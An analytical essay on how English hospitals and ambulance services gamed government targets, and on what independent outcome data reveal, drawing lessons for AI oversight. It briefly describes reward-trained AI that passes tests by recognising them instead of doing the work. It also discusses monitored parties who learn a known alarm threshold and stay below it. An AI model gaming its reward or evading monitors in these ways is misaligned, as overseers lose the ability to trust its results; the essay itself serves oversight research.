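# Independent outcome data and the success of gamed targets, in public institutions and in AI oversight

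## Targets, gaming and the claim about outside evidence

A target is a required level of a measured quantity, with rewards for reaching it or penalties for missing it. Governments use targets to steer hospitals, police forces and schools because ministers and officials cannot watch the work directly. Researchers have documented in many public services that the staff responsible for a target can often improve the figure without achieving the target's purpose. Yet some gamed targets have coincided with real improvement, including England's waiting-time targets for non-emergency hospital treatment.

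In 2000 the English government ruled that by the end of March 2001 no patient should wait more than 18 months for admission to hospital, and that the limit would fall in steps to six months by December 2005. It published each hospital's results, and managers of poor performers could lose their jobs. Scotland had shared England's health policy until it gained control of its own health service in 1999, and it did not adopt the targets. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) therefore compared the change in English waits from before the policy to after it with the change in Scottish waits over the same period. They estimated that the targets shortened the average wait by about 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, so hospitals had not simply treated fewer people.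 The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average rate of 1.7 per cent.

English hospitals also manipulated their waiting lists. Only patients on an "active" list counted towards the target. Managers and clinicians could remove a patient from the list, or suspend one as medically unready or unable to attend, in which case the days of the suspension were not counted. Both steps have legitimate uses, but Propper and colleagues found that hospitals took them more often when under pressure to meet the target. They measured pressure as the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would breach the limit that quarter unless treated. Each extra percentage point was associated with about 2 per cent more suspensions and 2.5 per cent more removals. There is no obvious medical reason why patients should become unfit for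 surgery more often in hospitals that are close to missing a target.

This manipulation does not account for the 13 days. The government counted people still on the list at a census date, whereas the researchers counted the days between the decision to admit a patient and the admission, which a suspension does not shorten. Removals are more troubling because patients who were never admitted were not in the sample. Propper and colleagues think the suspensions and removals were probably harmless, but they concede that their measures of quality are crude and cover only patients whom hospitals treated.

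One possible explanation for such cases is that the people in charge had evidence from outside the target (death records, surveys, audits, journalism) that limited the gaming. If so, this matters for people who oversee AI systems, who increasingly have to accept or reject work they cannot judge themselves.

### Gaming and its two forms

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, by Hood and Piotrowska, attributes the effect at least partly to a change in the incentives of the people who report the figure.

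Gaming means raising the measured result without the improvement that it should show, or while something that nobody measures gets worse. The word has no agreed definition. Hood and Piotrowska exclude outright lying and compare gaming to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. A wider definition that includes false figures is more useful for asking what an overseer can know, because a stretched category and an invented number look the same in the return that reaches the ministry. The overseer here is whoever sets the target and must judge whether an organisation has truly met it.

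Misreporting is gaming by altering, reclassifying or inventing the reported figures. From 1996 the standard for English ambulance services was to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Performance jumped once the standard counted heavily in the "star ratings", the government's published summary scores for health service organisations. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that part of the jump was false. Inspectors found evidence in a third of the ambulance services that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records the number of calls fell unevenly as response times lengthened, but in the altered records it spiked at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the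 standard.

Hood and Piotrowska explain the harm through the difference between a true and a reported value, which one can write as a sum:

R = T + B

Here the reported figure R is the sum of the true figure T and B, the bias that comes from having a reason to report high or low. Before anyone attaches a reward to the figure, B is likely to be close to zero, so R is a fair guide to T. Afterwards, a change in R from one year to the next combines the changes in T and B, and an overseer cannot separate them using the report alone.

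Output distortion is gaming that changes the work itself, improving the measured part at the expense of an unmeasured part. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and a parliamentary committee's account suggests that the true number was higher. In the sum above, B was zero because new patients did get their appointments sooner. Bevan and Hood put altered figures and altered work under the same heading, but it helps to separate them because detecting them takes different evidence. An auditor can find misreporting by checking a return against the underlying records, but the same check at the eye clinic would have found that the waiting times for new patients were accurate.

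### What the overseer cannot tell from the report

Bevan and Hood point out that a report that a target has been met is compatible with four quite different situations. In one, all is well in both measured and unmeasured work. In another, the measured work has improved as intended, but unmeasured work has suffered for it, as in the eye clinic.

An organisation can also meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose. The government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told a baffled Tony Blair that, as a result, patients in many places could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. The figure was accurate, but access to a doctor had got worse for anyone who wanted to plan a visit. Finally, an organisation may miss the target and hide the failure with false figures, as some ambulance services did.

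Bevan and Hood limit this claim to cases where the overseer does not know how many of the organisations under the target are honest. They describe four rough types. "Saints" report their own failures. In 2000, for example, the St George's hospital trust suspended its own heart and lung transplants after bad runs of results. "Honest triers" neither volunteer bad news nor doctor the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the overseer's aims but game the target when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share those aims at all and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients and who seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

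An overseer who knew that nearly all organisations were saints or honest triers could reasonably trust a good report. Bevan and Hood could not estimate the proportions for the English health service, though the studies they cite found gaming in between 7 and 33 per cent of the organisations examined. The proportions also change, because when gamers collect the rewards, honest organisations see what they lose by being honest, and some start gaming too.

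More reports of the same kind do not solve this problem for the overseer. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing the correlation between a performance measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the measure is rewarded. If the correlation drops, people are gaming the measure. The test is simple, but it requires separate data on the goal itself, which such reports do not provide. An overseer who had that data in time would depend much less on the measure in the first place.

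The English waiting lists illustrate the difference such data make. In 2006 Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how far the reported improvements in the health service were genuine and how far gaming had offset them. Two years later Propper and colleagues could say much more about waiting lists, because they had the comparison with Scotland and had matched English hospital records to the national register of deaths. In the matched records they found no sign that patients died more often in hospitals under greater pressure from the target.

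### Reward in AI training

Developers train many AI systems partly by reward. The system produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score resembles a target because training favours whatever raises it, whether or not that is what the developers wanted. For example, if software is scored on passing a set of tests, a program can score well by merely recognising the tests instead of doing the job.

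A developer who sees only the score is in much the same position as the ministry was with its returns. The cases differ in that a reward usually has no required level, only higher and lower values, and no career is at stake.

### The argument and its weak point

The case for thinking that public targets hold a lesson for AI oversight can be set out in five premises.

1. People whose work the targets measured gamed them.
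2. Some of those targets nevertheless brought real improvement.
3. In those cases, evidence from outside the target existed.
4. That evidence helped to produce the improvement.
5. People who oversee AI systems need such evidence for work that they cannot judge, and may lack it.

Independent outcome data is evidence about the result the target was meant to achieve, and it comes from a process that the people held to the target do not control. A register of deaths is a good example for hospitals, because hospitals do not keep it.

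English waiting lists satisfy the first three premises reasonably well, apart from the doubts about removed patients. Another candidate is the four-hour limit in English emergency departments, which Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, credit with a 14 per cent fall in mortality.

Premise 4 is the contested one. It is a causal claim, and the existence of death records alongside a successful target does not establish it. Propper and colleagues suggest that the waiting-time policy worked because staff shared the aim of ending long waits, hospitals knew years ahead how the limit would tighten and could reorganise for it, and the government was spending more on health at the time. They do not list outside data as a reason. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, point to sanctions as another possible cause. They compare England with Wales, which had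 similar policies, hospital organisation and resources before 2001. After that, the main difference was in the consequences for hospitals that failed.

There is also some direct evidence that the English overseers made little use of outside checks. Bevan and Hood liken the regime to Soviet production planning and describe an "audit hole" at its centre. Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and nobody audited it systematically. Evidence of gaming surfaced by chance, through particular inquiries or anecdotes. They raise the suspicion that central government preferred not to look. If so, the waiting lists improved even though the overseers hardly consulted the evidence that, according to premise 4, explains the improvement.

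This distinction matters a good deal for premise 5. If outside data help to produce good work, an AI developer without them can expect worse work. If they only help researchers recognise good work afterwards, a developer without them might still get good work without being able to tell. That is still serious, particularly where wrongly concluding that all is well would be harmful, but it is a different problem and needs a different remedy.

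### Exposure, confirmation and correction

Much of the confusion over premise 4 comes from running together three uses of outside data.

Exposure means using outside data to show that reported results are false. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public body that audited health service spending in England, spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

Confirmation means using outside data to show, often years later, that an improvement was real. Matching hospital records to the register of deaths is an example. Propper and colleagues published their working paper in October 2008, almost three years after the last step of the target took effect, so no hospital manager in 2003 could have acted on it.

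Correction means using outside data to change a target, or the conduct of the people subject to it, while the target is in force. For example, a health department would be correcting if it learned from a survey of eye patients that their follow-up appointments were being delayed, and promptly set a limit on those waits also.

Confirmation supports premise 2 but cannot support premise 4, because it comes after the improvement it confirms. Exposure can support premise 4 if people under the target expected it and behaved better for fear of it, which is plausible but hard to observe. Correction supports premise 4 most directly, and it should be possible to identify a decision that somebody made differently, at a known date, because of the outside data.

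## What makes outcome data independent of a target

Outcome data are independent of a target if the people held to the target do not produce the data and cannot easily influence them, and if the data do not share the target's errors. A hospital's gaming can still affect records that someone else keeps. Even data that nobody can tamper with may be useless to an overseer. Data are useful if they track the target's purpose, cover enough cases, arrive in time to act on, and reach someone with the power to act.

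### Independence

A standard test set by the state is not independent evidence of how well a school teaches if school staff can alter the answer sheets, as they could in Atlanta. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) recounts that an investigation found cheating on the 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools, where 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Even the register of deaths is only partly independent of the people it might be used to judge. Doctors certify the cause of death, and the murderer Harold Shipman certified false causes for patients he had killed, although the number of deaths in the register was still right.

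Staff can also change a figure without altering the record, even if somebody else compiles it. Surgeons, for example, can lower their death rates by turning away patients who are likely to die. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who stand to gain most from surgery. Only about 2 per cent of patients die, so one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year. Every entry in the record could be correct and the death rate could fall, even though some patients were worse off because they were refused an operation.

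Errors are harder to notice when the outcome data share them with the target. The definition of an immediately life-threatening call was loose enough that some English ambulance services put fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 per cent. If an inspector had timed the ambulances by satellite but taken the list of life-threatening calls from the service, the times would have been accurate, but the result would still have repeated any mistake in the list. A shared reward can have the same effect as a shared data source. In the Soviet Union, according to Bevan and Hood, the bodies that supervised enterprises had an interest in the same success indicators as the enterprises, so they deliberately ignored gaming or even encouraged it. A supervisor's agreement with a factory's report was therefore very weak evidence that the report was accurate.

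### Usefulness

Outcome data has to measure what the target is meant to improve. Death records would have been no help at the eye clinic that postponed its follow-up appointments, because sight loss is not usually fatal. Bevan and Hood cite a comparison of hospitals' star ratings with the quality of their adult critical care, which found no relationship, so the ratings were no guide to a hospital's intensive care.

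Outcome data cover too few patients to judge cancer surgery at many American hospitals. *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults* found that a quarter of hospitals performed fewer than ten such operations on traditional Medicare patients over three years. With so few patients, a single death could be due to either poor surgery or chance.

Good data often come too late. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a review in which Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected from other local doctors. Baker estimated an excess of 175 women and 49 men by 1998 among patients aged 65 or over who died at home or in the surgery. A year after his report, a public inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group. But Baker reported in 2001,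 three years after Shipman's arrest.

Finally, somebody with power has to read the data. In the 1990s, the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had a very high death rate. The hospital did not try to conceal this, and what was happening distressed the staff, but it took a major scandal and an official inquiry to deal with the problem. Bevan and Hood think a visit by inspectors might have revealed the problem where statistics alone did not.

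An overseer does not always need all of this. Late data are usually good enough for confirmation, as Baker's figures were. For correction, the data must also arrive promptly and reach someone with the power to act on them.

### A small model

A little algebra shows what goes wrong when independence fails. Let R be the rise in the reported figure since the target began, q the true gain and g the part that comes from gaming. Let Y be the change in an outside measure over the same period:

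R = q + g

Y = bq + cg + noise

Here b is how much the outside measure changes per unit of true gain, and c is how much it changes per unit of gaming. Independence means c = 0. The noise is everything else that affects the outside measure, including chance, and it should be unrelated to the errors in the report.

In an invented example, a hospital reports an improvement of 10 points, and the overseer knows from earlier research that the outside measure rises by b = 0.5 for each point of true gain. The outside measure rises by 2. Leaving noise aside, the true gain is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points, so gaming accounts for the other 6.

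Now suppose gaming also raises the outside measure, with c = 0.3. The hospital's q is still 4 and its g is still 6, but Y is now 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8. An overseer who still assumes independence divides 3.8 by 0.5 and concludes that the true gain was 7.6 points, nearly twice the actual gain. In general, the overseer overstates the gain by (c/b) × g, so the error grows with the amount of gaming.

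If c were as large as b, the outside measure would rise by 5 and the overseer would infer a true gain of 10. The two sources would agree perfectly, but their agreement would not be evidence that the gain was real. The overseer cannot work out c from these figures, because they give two equations with three unknowns. Support for c = 0 has to come from elsewhere, usually from knowing who collects the data and how.

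When gaming does real harm, as at the eye clinic, a good outside measure should register that harm as a negative c. With c = –0.1, the measure would rise by only 1.4, and the overseer would estimate the true gain at 2.8 instead of 4. That underestimates the improvement in the measured work, but the 1.4 fairly reflects how patients fared overall. The danger for an overseer is gaming that improves the outside measure without helping anybody.

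The same equations show why purpose and coverage matter. The overseer estimates q by dividing the rise in the outside measure by b, which magnifies any error in that measure. If b is 0.5, an error of 1 in the outside measure becomes an error of 2 in the estimated gain. If the measure barely tracks the purpose of the target and b is 0.1, the error becomes 10, as large as the whole reported improvement. The overseer also needs a roughly correct value for b. If b were really 0.25, the original rise of 2 would imply a true gain of 8 points, not 4.

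### How many deaths it takes

Deaths are hard to fake, but they are also rare, so chance has a large effect on the death rate in any small group. Suppose, for illustration, that 2.9 per cent of patients died before a policy and 2.5 per cent afterwards, a proportional fall close to the one that Gruber, Hoe and Stoye credit to England's emergency target. An overseer would need data on many patients to be fairly sure of detecting that fall.

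The usual standard is 80 per cent power at 5 per cent significance. This means that a real fall of that size would show up four times in five, while a comparison in which nothing had changed would give a false positive one time in twenty. For death rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.029 and 0.025, the formula gives about 26,000 patients before the policy and another 26,000 after it. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator.

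A national policy easily covers that many patients, but a single surgeon does not. Comparing the surgeon with a known national rate cuts the number needed to about 13,000 operations, which would still take some 65 years at 200 operations a year. Larger differences can be detected with fewer operations. A surgeon whose patients died at twice the national rate, 5.8 per cent instead of 2.9, would stand out after about 330 operations, but by then nine or ten more patients would have died than at the national rate.

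The English health service began publishing individual surgeons' death rates in June 2013. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* records the worry at the time that surgeons might not perform a given operation often enough for anyone to identify the bad ones reliably. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* supports this worry for pancreatic surgery. It reports that a surgeon who performs 50 such operations a year would need a death rate more than five times the average to be detected by a test that wrongly flags only one ordinary surgeon in a thousand.

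Measures other than death do not necessarily solve the problem. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an analysis of 2,724 physicians in 51 Illinois hospitals, using 30 months of data on seven outcomes. The median reliability was 0.1, which on the usual definition means that only about a tenth of the variation between physicians reflected real differences in their results. An overseer can therefore have good evidence that a policy worked on average but almost none about which surgeons or small hospitals made it work.

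### Paying on the outside measure or only watching it

Economic theory gives some support for tying rewards to outside data, but also a strong warning against it. The idea is appealing because these data can be so informative about a whole health service that using them would seem to remove the need to worry about the report.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that an employer who cannot see how hard somebody works should base pay on an extra piece of evidence, as well as on results, if and only if it adds information about what the worker did. Economists call this the informativeness principle. In burglary insurance, for example, whether a burglary happened is some evidence about whether the householder locked the doors. If locks affect only the chance of a burglary and not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss adds no information about the locks. The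 householder should then pay a fixed amount of the loss from any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest.

Even a very noisy measure can still be useful evidence. Rewarding it makes pay depend partly on luck, but if the employer keeps the reward small enough, it improves the incentive while adding almost no risk. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust result in this field.

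It is easy to read too much into it. Holmstrom assumes that the evidence costs nothing to collect and use, and proves that its value is positive without saying how large. In the simplest case, where pay rises in proportion to one measure of one task, Holmström gives a formula for how strong the reward should be:

a = 1 ÷ (1 + rvk)

A value of 1 would give the worker everything each extra unit of work is worth. The other letters stand for the worker's dislike of risk (r), the variance of the noise (v) and how steeply the burden of effort rises (k). With r and k both set to 1, a variance of 1 gives half the full reward and a variance of 9 gives a tenth. One surgeon's death rate is so noisy that the right reward for improving it would be close to nothing.

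A more serious difficulty for an overseer who faces gaming is that the 1979 model assumes the worker chooses only how hard to work and cannot manipulate the evidence. On that assumption, a measure with c = 0 keeps c = 0 however much money depends on it. Real hospital staff can manipulate the evidence, and if their pay depended on Y, they would have a reason to look for forms of gaming that raised Y as well.

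Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that when workers have several tasks, rewards affect how they divide their attention as well as how hard they work. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and written expression, which the tests do not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes over details, and without some care the job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the builder to attend only to the deadline. The best contract is therefore a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

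The result depends on assumptions that will not always hold. Attention has to move freely from one task to the other, and the unmeasured task has to be essential. The builder must also be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend this last assumption by arguing that people may enjoy working up to a point, but the result depends heavily on it, because fixed pay would get no work from staff who worked only for a bonus.

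The multitask result still allows paying on outside data. If the outside measure covers work that the target misses, rewarding it can protect that work and let the overseer safely put a stronger reward on the target. But the two rewards have to be balanced. Holmström shows that when time spent on one task reduces the time left for the other, the rewards should be equal, and both should be weaker when the neglected task is harder to measure well.

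Holmström also treats manipulation as a second task, with measured output equal to the sum of useful and worthless work, as in the equation for R above. For example, under pressure to meet sales goals, some managers at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The number of accounts rose, but the unauthorized accounts had no real activity and earned the bank only $2.6 million. Account activity would have been a good outside measure at that point because the managers had no reason to fake it, though a bonus for activity would have given them a reason.

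Watching the outside measure without paying on it better preserves the quality of the data, but data that never affect anybody will not restrain gaming. One compromise is to use outside evidence occasionally and without warning. Holmstrom shows that an employer can save money by collecting evidence only at random, or only after bad results, and that the evidence still keeps some value. If a check is very accurate and the penalty heavy enough, even a tiny chance of a check is enough. Public services may find heavy penalties hard to impose because, as Bevan and Hood note, dismissing public managers can be difficult.

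### A murderer who knows about the monitoring

Shipman's case shows how much monitoring alone can change what people can learn from outcome data. Statisticians have analysed his record with a method that factories developed in the Second World War to monitor armaments production. It keeps a running score of how far deaths among a doctor's patients exceed the expected number, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Spiegelhalter and Best report that one version would in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, just before he killed a woman whom they count as his 65th victim. Bevan and Hood report that the monitoring recommended by the public inquiry would have detected him in 1988. Either alarm would have come at least ten years before his arrest in 1998, but death rates for individual family doctors had never been available to monitor.

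Bevan and Hood doubt that the method would have caught Shipman if he had known about it. He could apparently stop killing when he felt suspected. They argue that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the total of his murders and his other patients' deaths below it. The historical data gave a reliable signal because Shipman did not know that anyone would use them this way. Bevan and Hood conclude that an open monitoring system would probably miss another murderer like him while casting suspicion on innocent doctors.

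Spiegelhalter and Best report a trial of the method on 1,009 family doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. If the 1,009 doctors were typical, monitoring all 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 300 innocent ones.

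The first half is more persuasive about detecting murders than about preventing them. Shipman could not have removed a death from the register, so to stay below a known threshold he would have had to kill fewer people. A system that never caught him might therefore still have saved lives. How many would depend on the gap between the expected number of deaths and the number that triggers an alarm, which has to be wide for a single doctor because deaths among so few patients vary a lot by chance. But the overseer could no longer be reassured by the absence of an alarm, since the doctor might be innocent or might be keeping his killings below the threshold.

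Bevan and Hood would therefore keep some of the monitoring unpredictable. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working or what speed sets them off. A murderer who did not know the threshold could not work out how many patients he could kill without setting off an alarm. Secrecy would not help innocent doctors who were flagged. Spiegelhalter and Best would treat an alarm only as a reason to investigate, cautiously and in several stages, because they expect many alarms to come from faulty data or an unusual mix of patients.

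## Time targets in emergency departments

England has a target that limits how long patients spend in hospital emergency departments. Hospitals gamed this target, and outside evidence about it includes patient surveys and death records. The surveys appeared within a few years of the first results, but researchers did not publish the most convincing evidence from death records until 2018.

### The four-hour rule

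The government announced the four-hour limit for England in 2000. The clock starts when a patient arrives and stops when staff admit the patient to a ward, discharge them or transfer them to another hospital, so the four hours include treatment as well as waiting. From 2000–01 the star ratings required hospitals to meet the limit for more patients each year. The full rule took effect in December 2004 and required hospitals to meet the limit for 98 per cent of patients. The government lowered this to 95 per cent in November 2010.

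Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. The government at first paid hospitals that reached the required level early, and later fined those that fell short. Gruber and colleagues, who convert the sums to dollars, report that in 2011/12 a hospital that missed the 95 per cent target in a given week paid $300 for every patient who had stayed beyond four hours, while it earned only $140 from the average emergency patient.

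Hospitals reorganised their emergency departments to meet the time target. They installed computer systems that tracked each patient's time and alerted doctors, for example by changing the colour of the patient's name on the screen after three hours. Most departments also employed people to watch the times and warn doctors when a decision was due.

The health service still reports its results against the four-hour limit. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced a record number of patients seen within four hours. According to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*, more than 2.5 million people attended in October 2026, the most in any month so far. A record number of patients seen on time is weak evidence of better performance when attendance is also at a record high, because the number can rise while the share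 falls. The public spending auditor gives a less favourable assessment in the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*.

### How hospitals gamed the limit

Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals responded to the target in its early years. Doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association, their trade union, reported that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. Patients really were treated faster in those weeks, but the results were a poor guide to the rest of the year. Hospitals also cancelled operations planned for the same period, presumably to free beds and staff for emergency patients.

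Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until the department was confident it could deal with them within four hours. A waiting ambulance could not answer another call, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which a patient died. Hospitals also had to find a bed within 12 hours for any emergency patient they admitted. Some met this limit by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

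Counting a trolley as a bed is misreporting, which an inspector could expose by walking down the hallway. Cancelled operations and queues of ambulances are output distortion. An auditor who checked only the department's recorded times would have missed the cancellations and queues, because those times could all have been correct.

Waiting times also bunched at four hours, which is another sign of gaming but a harder one to interpret. The peak was much less pronounced than the one at eight minutes in the altered ambulance records. If a record shows that a patient left after 3 hours and 58 minutes, staff may have treated the patient faster, sent the patient to a ward just to stop the clock, or entered a false time.

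### What patients said about their waits

Independent surveys asked patients how long they had spent in the emergency department. In 2002/03, according to official figures, 139 of 158 hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals) dealt with 90 per cent of their patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of surveyed patients reported spending four hours or less there. In 2004/05 the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent.

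The two official figures cannot be compared directly, because the one for 2002/03 counts trusts that reached a certain level and the one for 2004/05 is a share of patients. A better starting point is the National Audit Office's figure for 2002, when 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments and 77 per cent were within the limit. On that basis, the official share rose by 19 points, from 77 to 96 per cent, while the survey share rose by 8 points, from 69 to 77 per cent. The periods do not match exactly, since the official starting figure is for 2002 and the first survey is for 2002/03.

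The 77 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the count of 139 trusts. If the trusts were of similar size, 139 of them at 90 per cent would put the national share above 79 per cent, even if the other 19 saw nobody on time. Perhaps waits fell quickly in early 2003, or perhaps the count comes from a short period in which many trusts had brought in extra staff.

The surveys are too imprecise to show how much of the 19-point improvement was real. The answer would be only 8 points if each point of true improvement raised the survey figure by one point and gaming did not affect it. But patients do not time their visits precisely, and some may count time in an ambulance or corridor that the official figures exclude. Even if patients overestimated their visits by the same few minutes in both surveys, this would lower the second survey's figure more, because by then many patients were leaving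 just before the limit. Someone who left after 3 hours and 55 minutes could easily remember it as more than four hours. The gap between the official and survey figures could therefore have widened without any increase in false reporting.

Honest mistakes in the official data are another possibility. The National Audit Office found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time patients spent in the department, and some of their computer systems were more than ten years old. The surveys cast serious doubt on the claim that 96 per cent of patients were within the limit, but they support the claim that waits had become shorter, because both series rose. They came out in 2004 and 2005, early enough for the government to have used them to make corrections.

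### A study that found no side effects

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined data from 2003 to 2006 for all 155 English hospital trusts. They tested for two kinds of side effect. In effort substitution, staff do less of the work that isn't measured. In gaming, which they define more narrowly than this report does, staff make the measured result look better than it is. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted for this target.

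This finding is hard to reconcile with the ambulances and the cancelled operations. Both may be true, because reports of gaming came to light haphazardly and show only that it happened, not how common it was. Data from every trust are a better guide to the typical hospital, but an average can hide bad practice at a few hospitals, and some gaming may not appear in the data. The finding makes it less likely that gaming explains most of the improvement, but the reported incidents may still have been harmful.

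Kelman and Friedman released a first version of their study in August 2007, while the target was in force, so ministers could have read it in time to act. But the study found no side effects, so it gave them no reason to change the target.

### How bunching can reveal an effect on deaths

Gruber and colleagues used a method from research on taxation to study whether the four-hour target affected patients' health. The target applied to all English hospitals at once, so they had no hospitals without it for comparison. They also could not compare waits before and after the policy, because nobody had collected systematic data on waits before 2004. Economists use the method when a tax rate jumps at a certain income. Some people keep their incomes just below that level, and the size of the cluster can be used to estimate the effect of the tax.

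The hospital records cover 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Dates of death came from the Office for National Statistics, the government's statistical agency. Anonymised identifiers linked each patient's visits to any record of death.

Gruber and colleagues first counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arrival. The count rises steeply just before the four-hour target, at 240 minutes, and drops after it. To estimate the pattern without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to the counts before 180 minutes and after 400, where they assumed the target made no difference, and used the curve to estimate the counts in between. They chose the upper limit so that the surplus of departures before 240 minutes matched the shortage after it, since each extra early departure should be a patient who would otherwise have left later.

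The difference between the actual counts and the curve gives the effect on waiting times. The target cut the average visit by 7 minutes across all patients, and by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent, for those in the affected range of 180 to 400 minutes. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left an average of 59 minutes sooner.

Deaths need an extra step because the target changes which patients leave in the fourth hour. Some of them would otherwise have stayed longer, and patients with long stays tend to be more seriously ill. The death rate among fourth-hour patients could therefore rise even if the target did nobody any harm. To allow for this, Gruber and colleagues calculate the death rate that one would expect if the target had moved patients without affecting their health:

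D = s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₂

Here s is the share of fourth-hour patients who would have left in that hour anyway, d₁ is their expected death rate, and d₂ is the expected death rate of the rest, who would have left later. The share comes from the curve for the counts, and the two death rates come from a similar curve for deaths by length of visit. If the actual death rate is lower than D, the target appears to have saved lives.

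For example, suppose 70 per cent of fourth-hour patients would have left then anyway and had an expected death rate of 2.5 per cent, while the other 30 per cent had an expected rate of 3.8 per cent. D would be 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 3.8, or about 2.9 per cent. If 2.5 per cent of all fourth-hour patients died, the target would have prevented about 4 deaths per 1,000 of them.

Those inputs are invented, but the result is close to the real one. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 30-day mortality fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, and that one-year mortality, which is much higher, fell by 3.1 per cent. They calculate that in 2012/13 about 17,800 patients survived for at least 30 days because of the target.

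### Extra admissions and shorter waits

The target also distorted medical decisions. The chance that a fourth-hour patient was admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent. Yet Gruber and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of procedures or the length of hospital stays. They concluded that many of the extra admissions were placeholders that staff used to stop the waiting-time clock. The government still paid for them, and spending on ward care rose by about $126 per patient, or 5 per cent.

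Gruber and colleagues estimate that saving these lives cost $43,000 for each extra year of life, on the cautious assumption that the benefit lasts only one year. That is just above the $28,000 to $42,000 that they give as the British benchmark for a worthwhile treatment.

Since the target both shortened visits and increased admissions, either change could have saved the lives. Gruber and colleagues looked for groups of patients in which only one of the two varied. They first divided patients into 36 groups by diagnosis. In the groups with the most dangerous conditions, the target cut waits more than in other groups but did not increase admissions more. Deaths fell most in these groups, which suggests that shorter waits were the cause.

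They then compared days when the wards were full with days when beds were free. On crowded days the target led to fewer extra admissions but had much the same effect on waits. If the extra admissions had been saving lives, the benefit should have shrunk on those days, but it did not.

The causes of death fit this explanation too. Circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which need rapid treatment, account for about 70 per cent of the reduction in deaths. Deaths from cancer, where an hour in the emergency department should make little difference, did not fall significantly. About half of the time saved was before treatment began. Most of the rest came from shorter treatment in the department, which let admitted patients see a specialist sooner. Gruber and colleagues call the evidence that shorter waits reduced deaths highly suggestive, but do not claim to have proved that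 they did.

### Where the estimate could go wrong

The method assumes that the target did not affect patients who would have left within three hours. If doctors neglected these patients to rush others out before the limit, the study would miss that harm and overstate the average cut in waiting times. To check for this, Gruber and colleagues examined what happened to new arrivals when many patients were close to the four-hour limit. New arrivals likely to need more than three hours waited longer, but there was no sign of a similar delay for those likely to leave sooner. Starting the affected range at 160 or 200 minutes instead of 180 made little difference to the results.

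A harder assumption to check is that the patients the target moved forward were similar to those who still stayed beyond four hours. If doctors hurried healthier patients through and left the sickest until later, the fourth-hour group would have a low death rate even if the target saved no lives.

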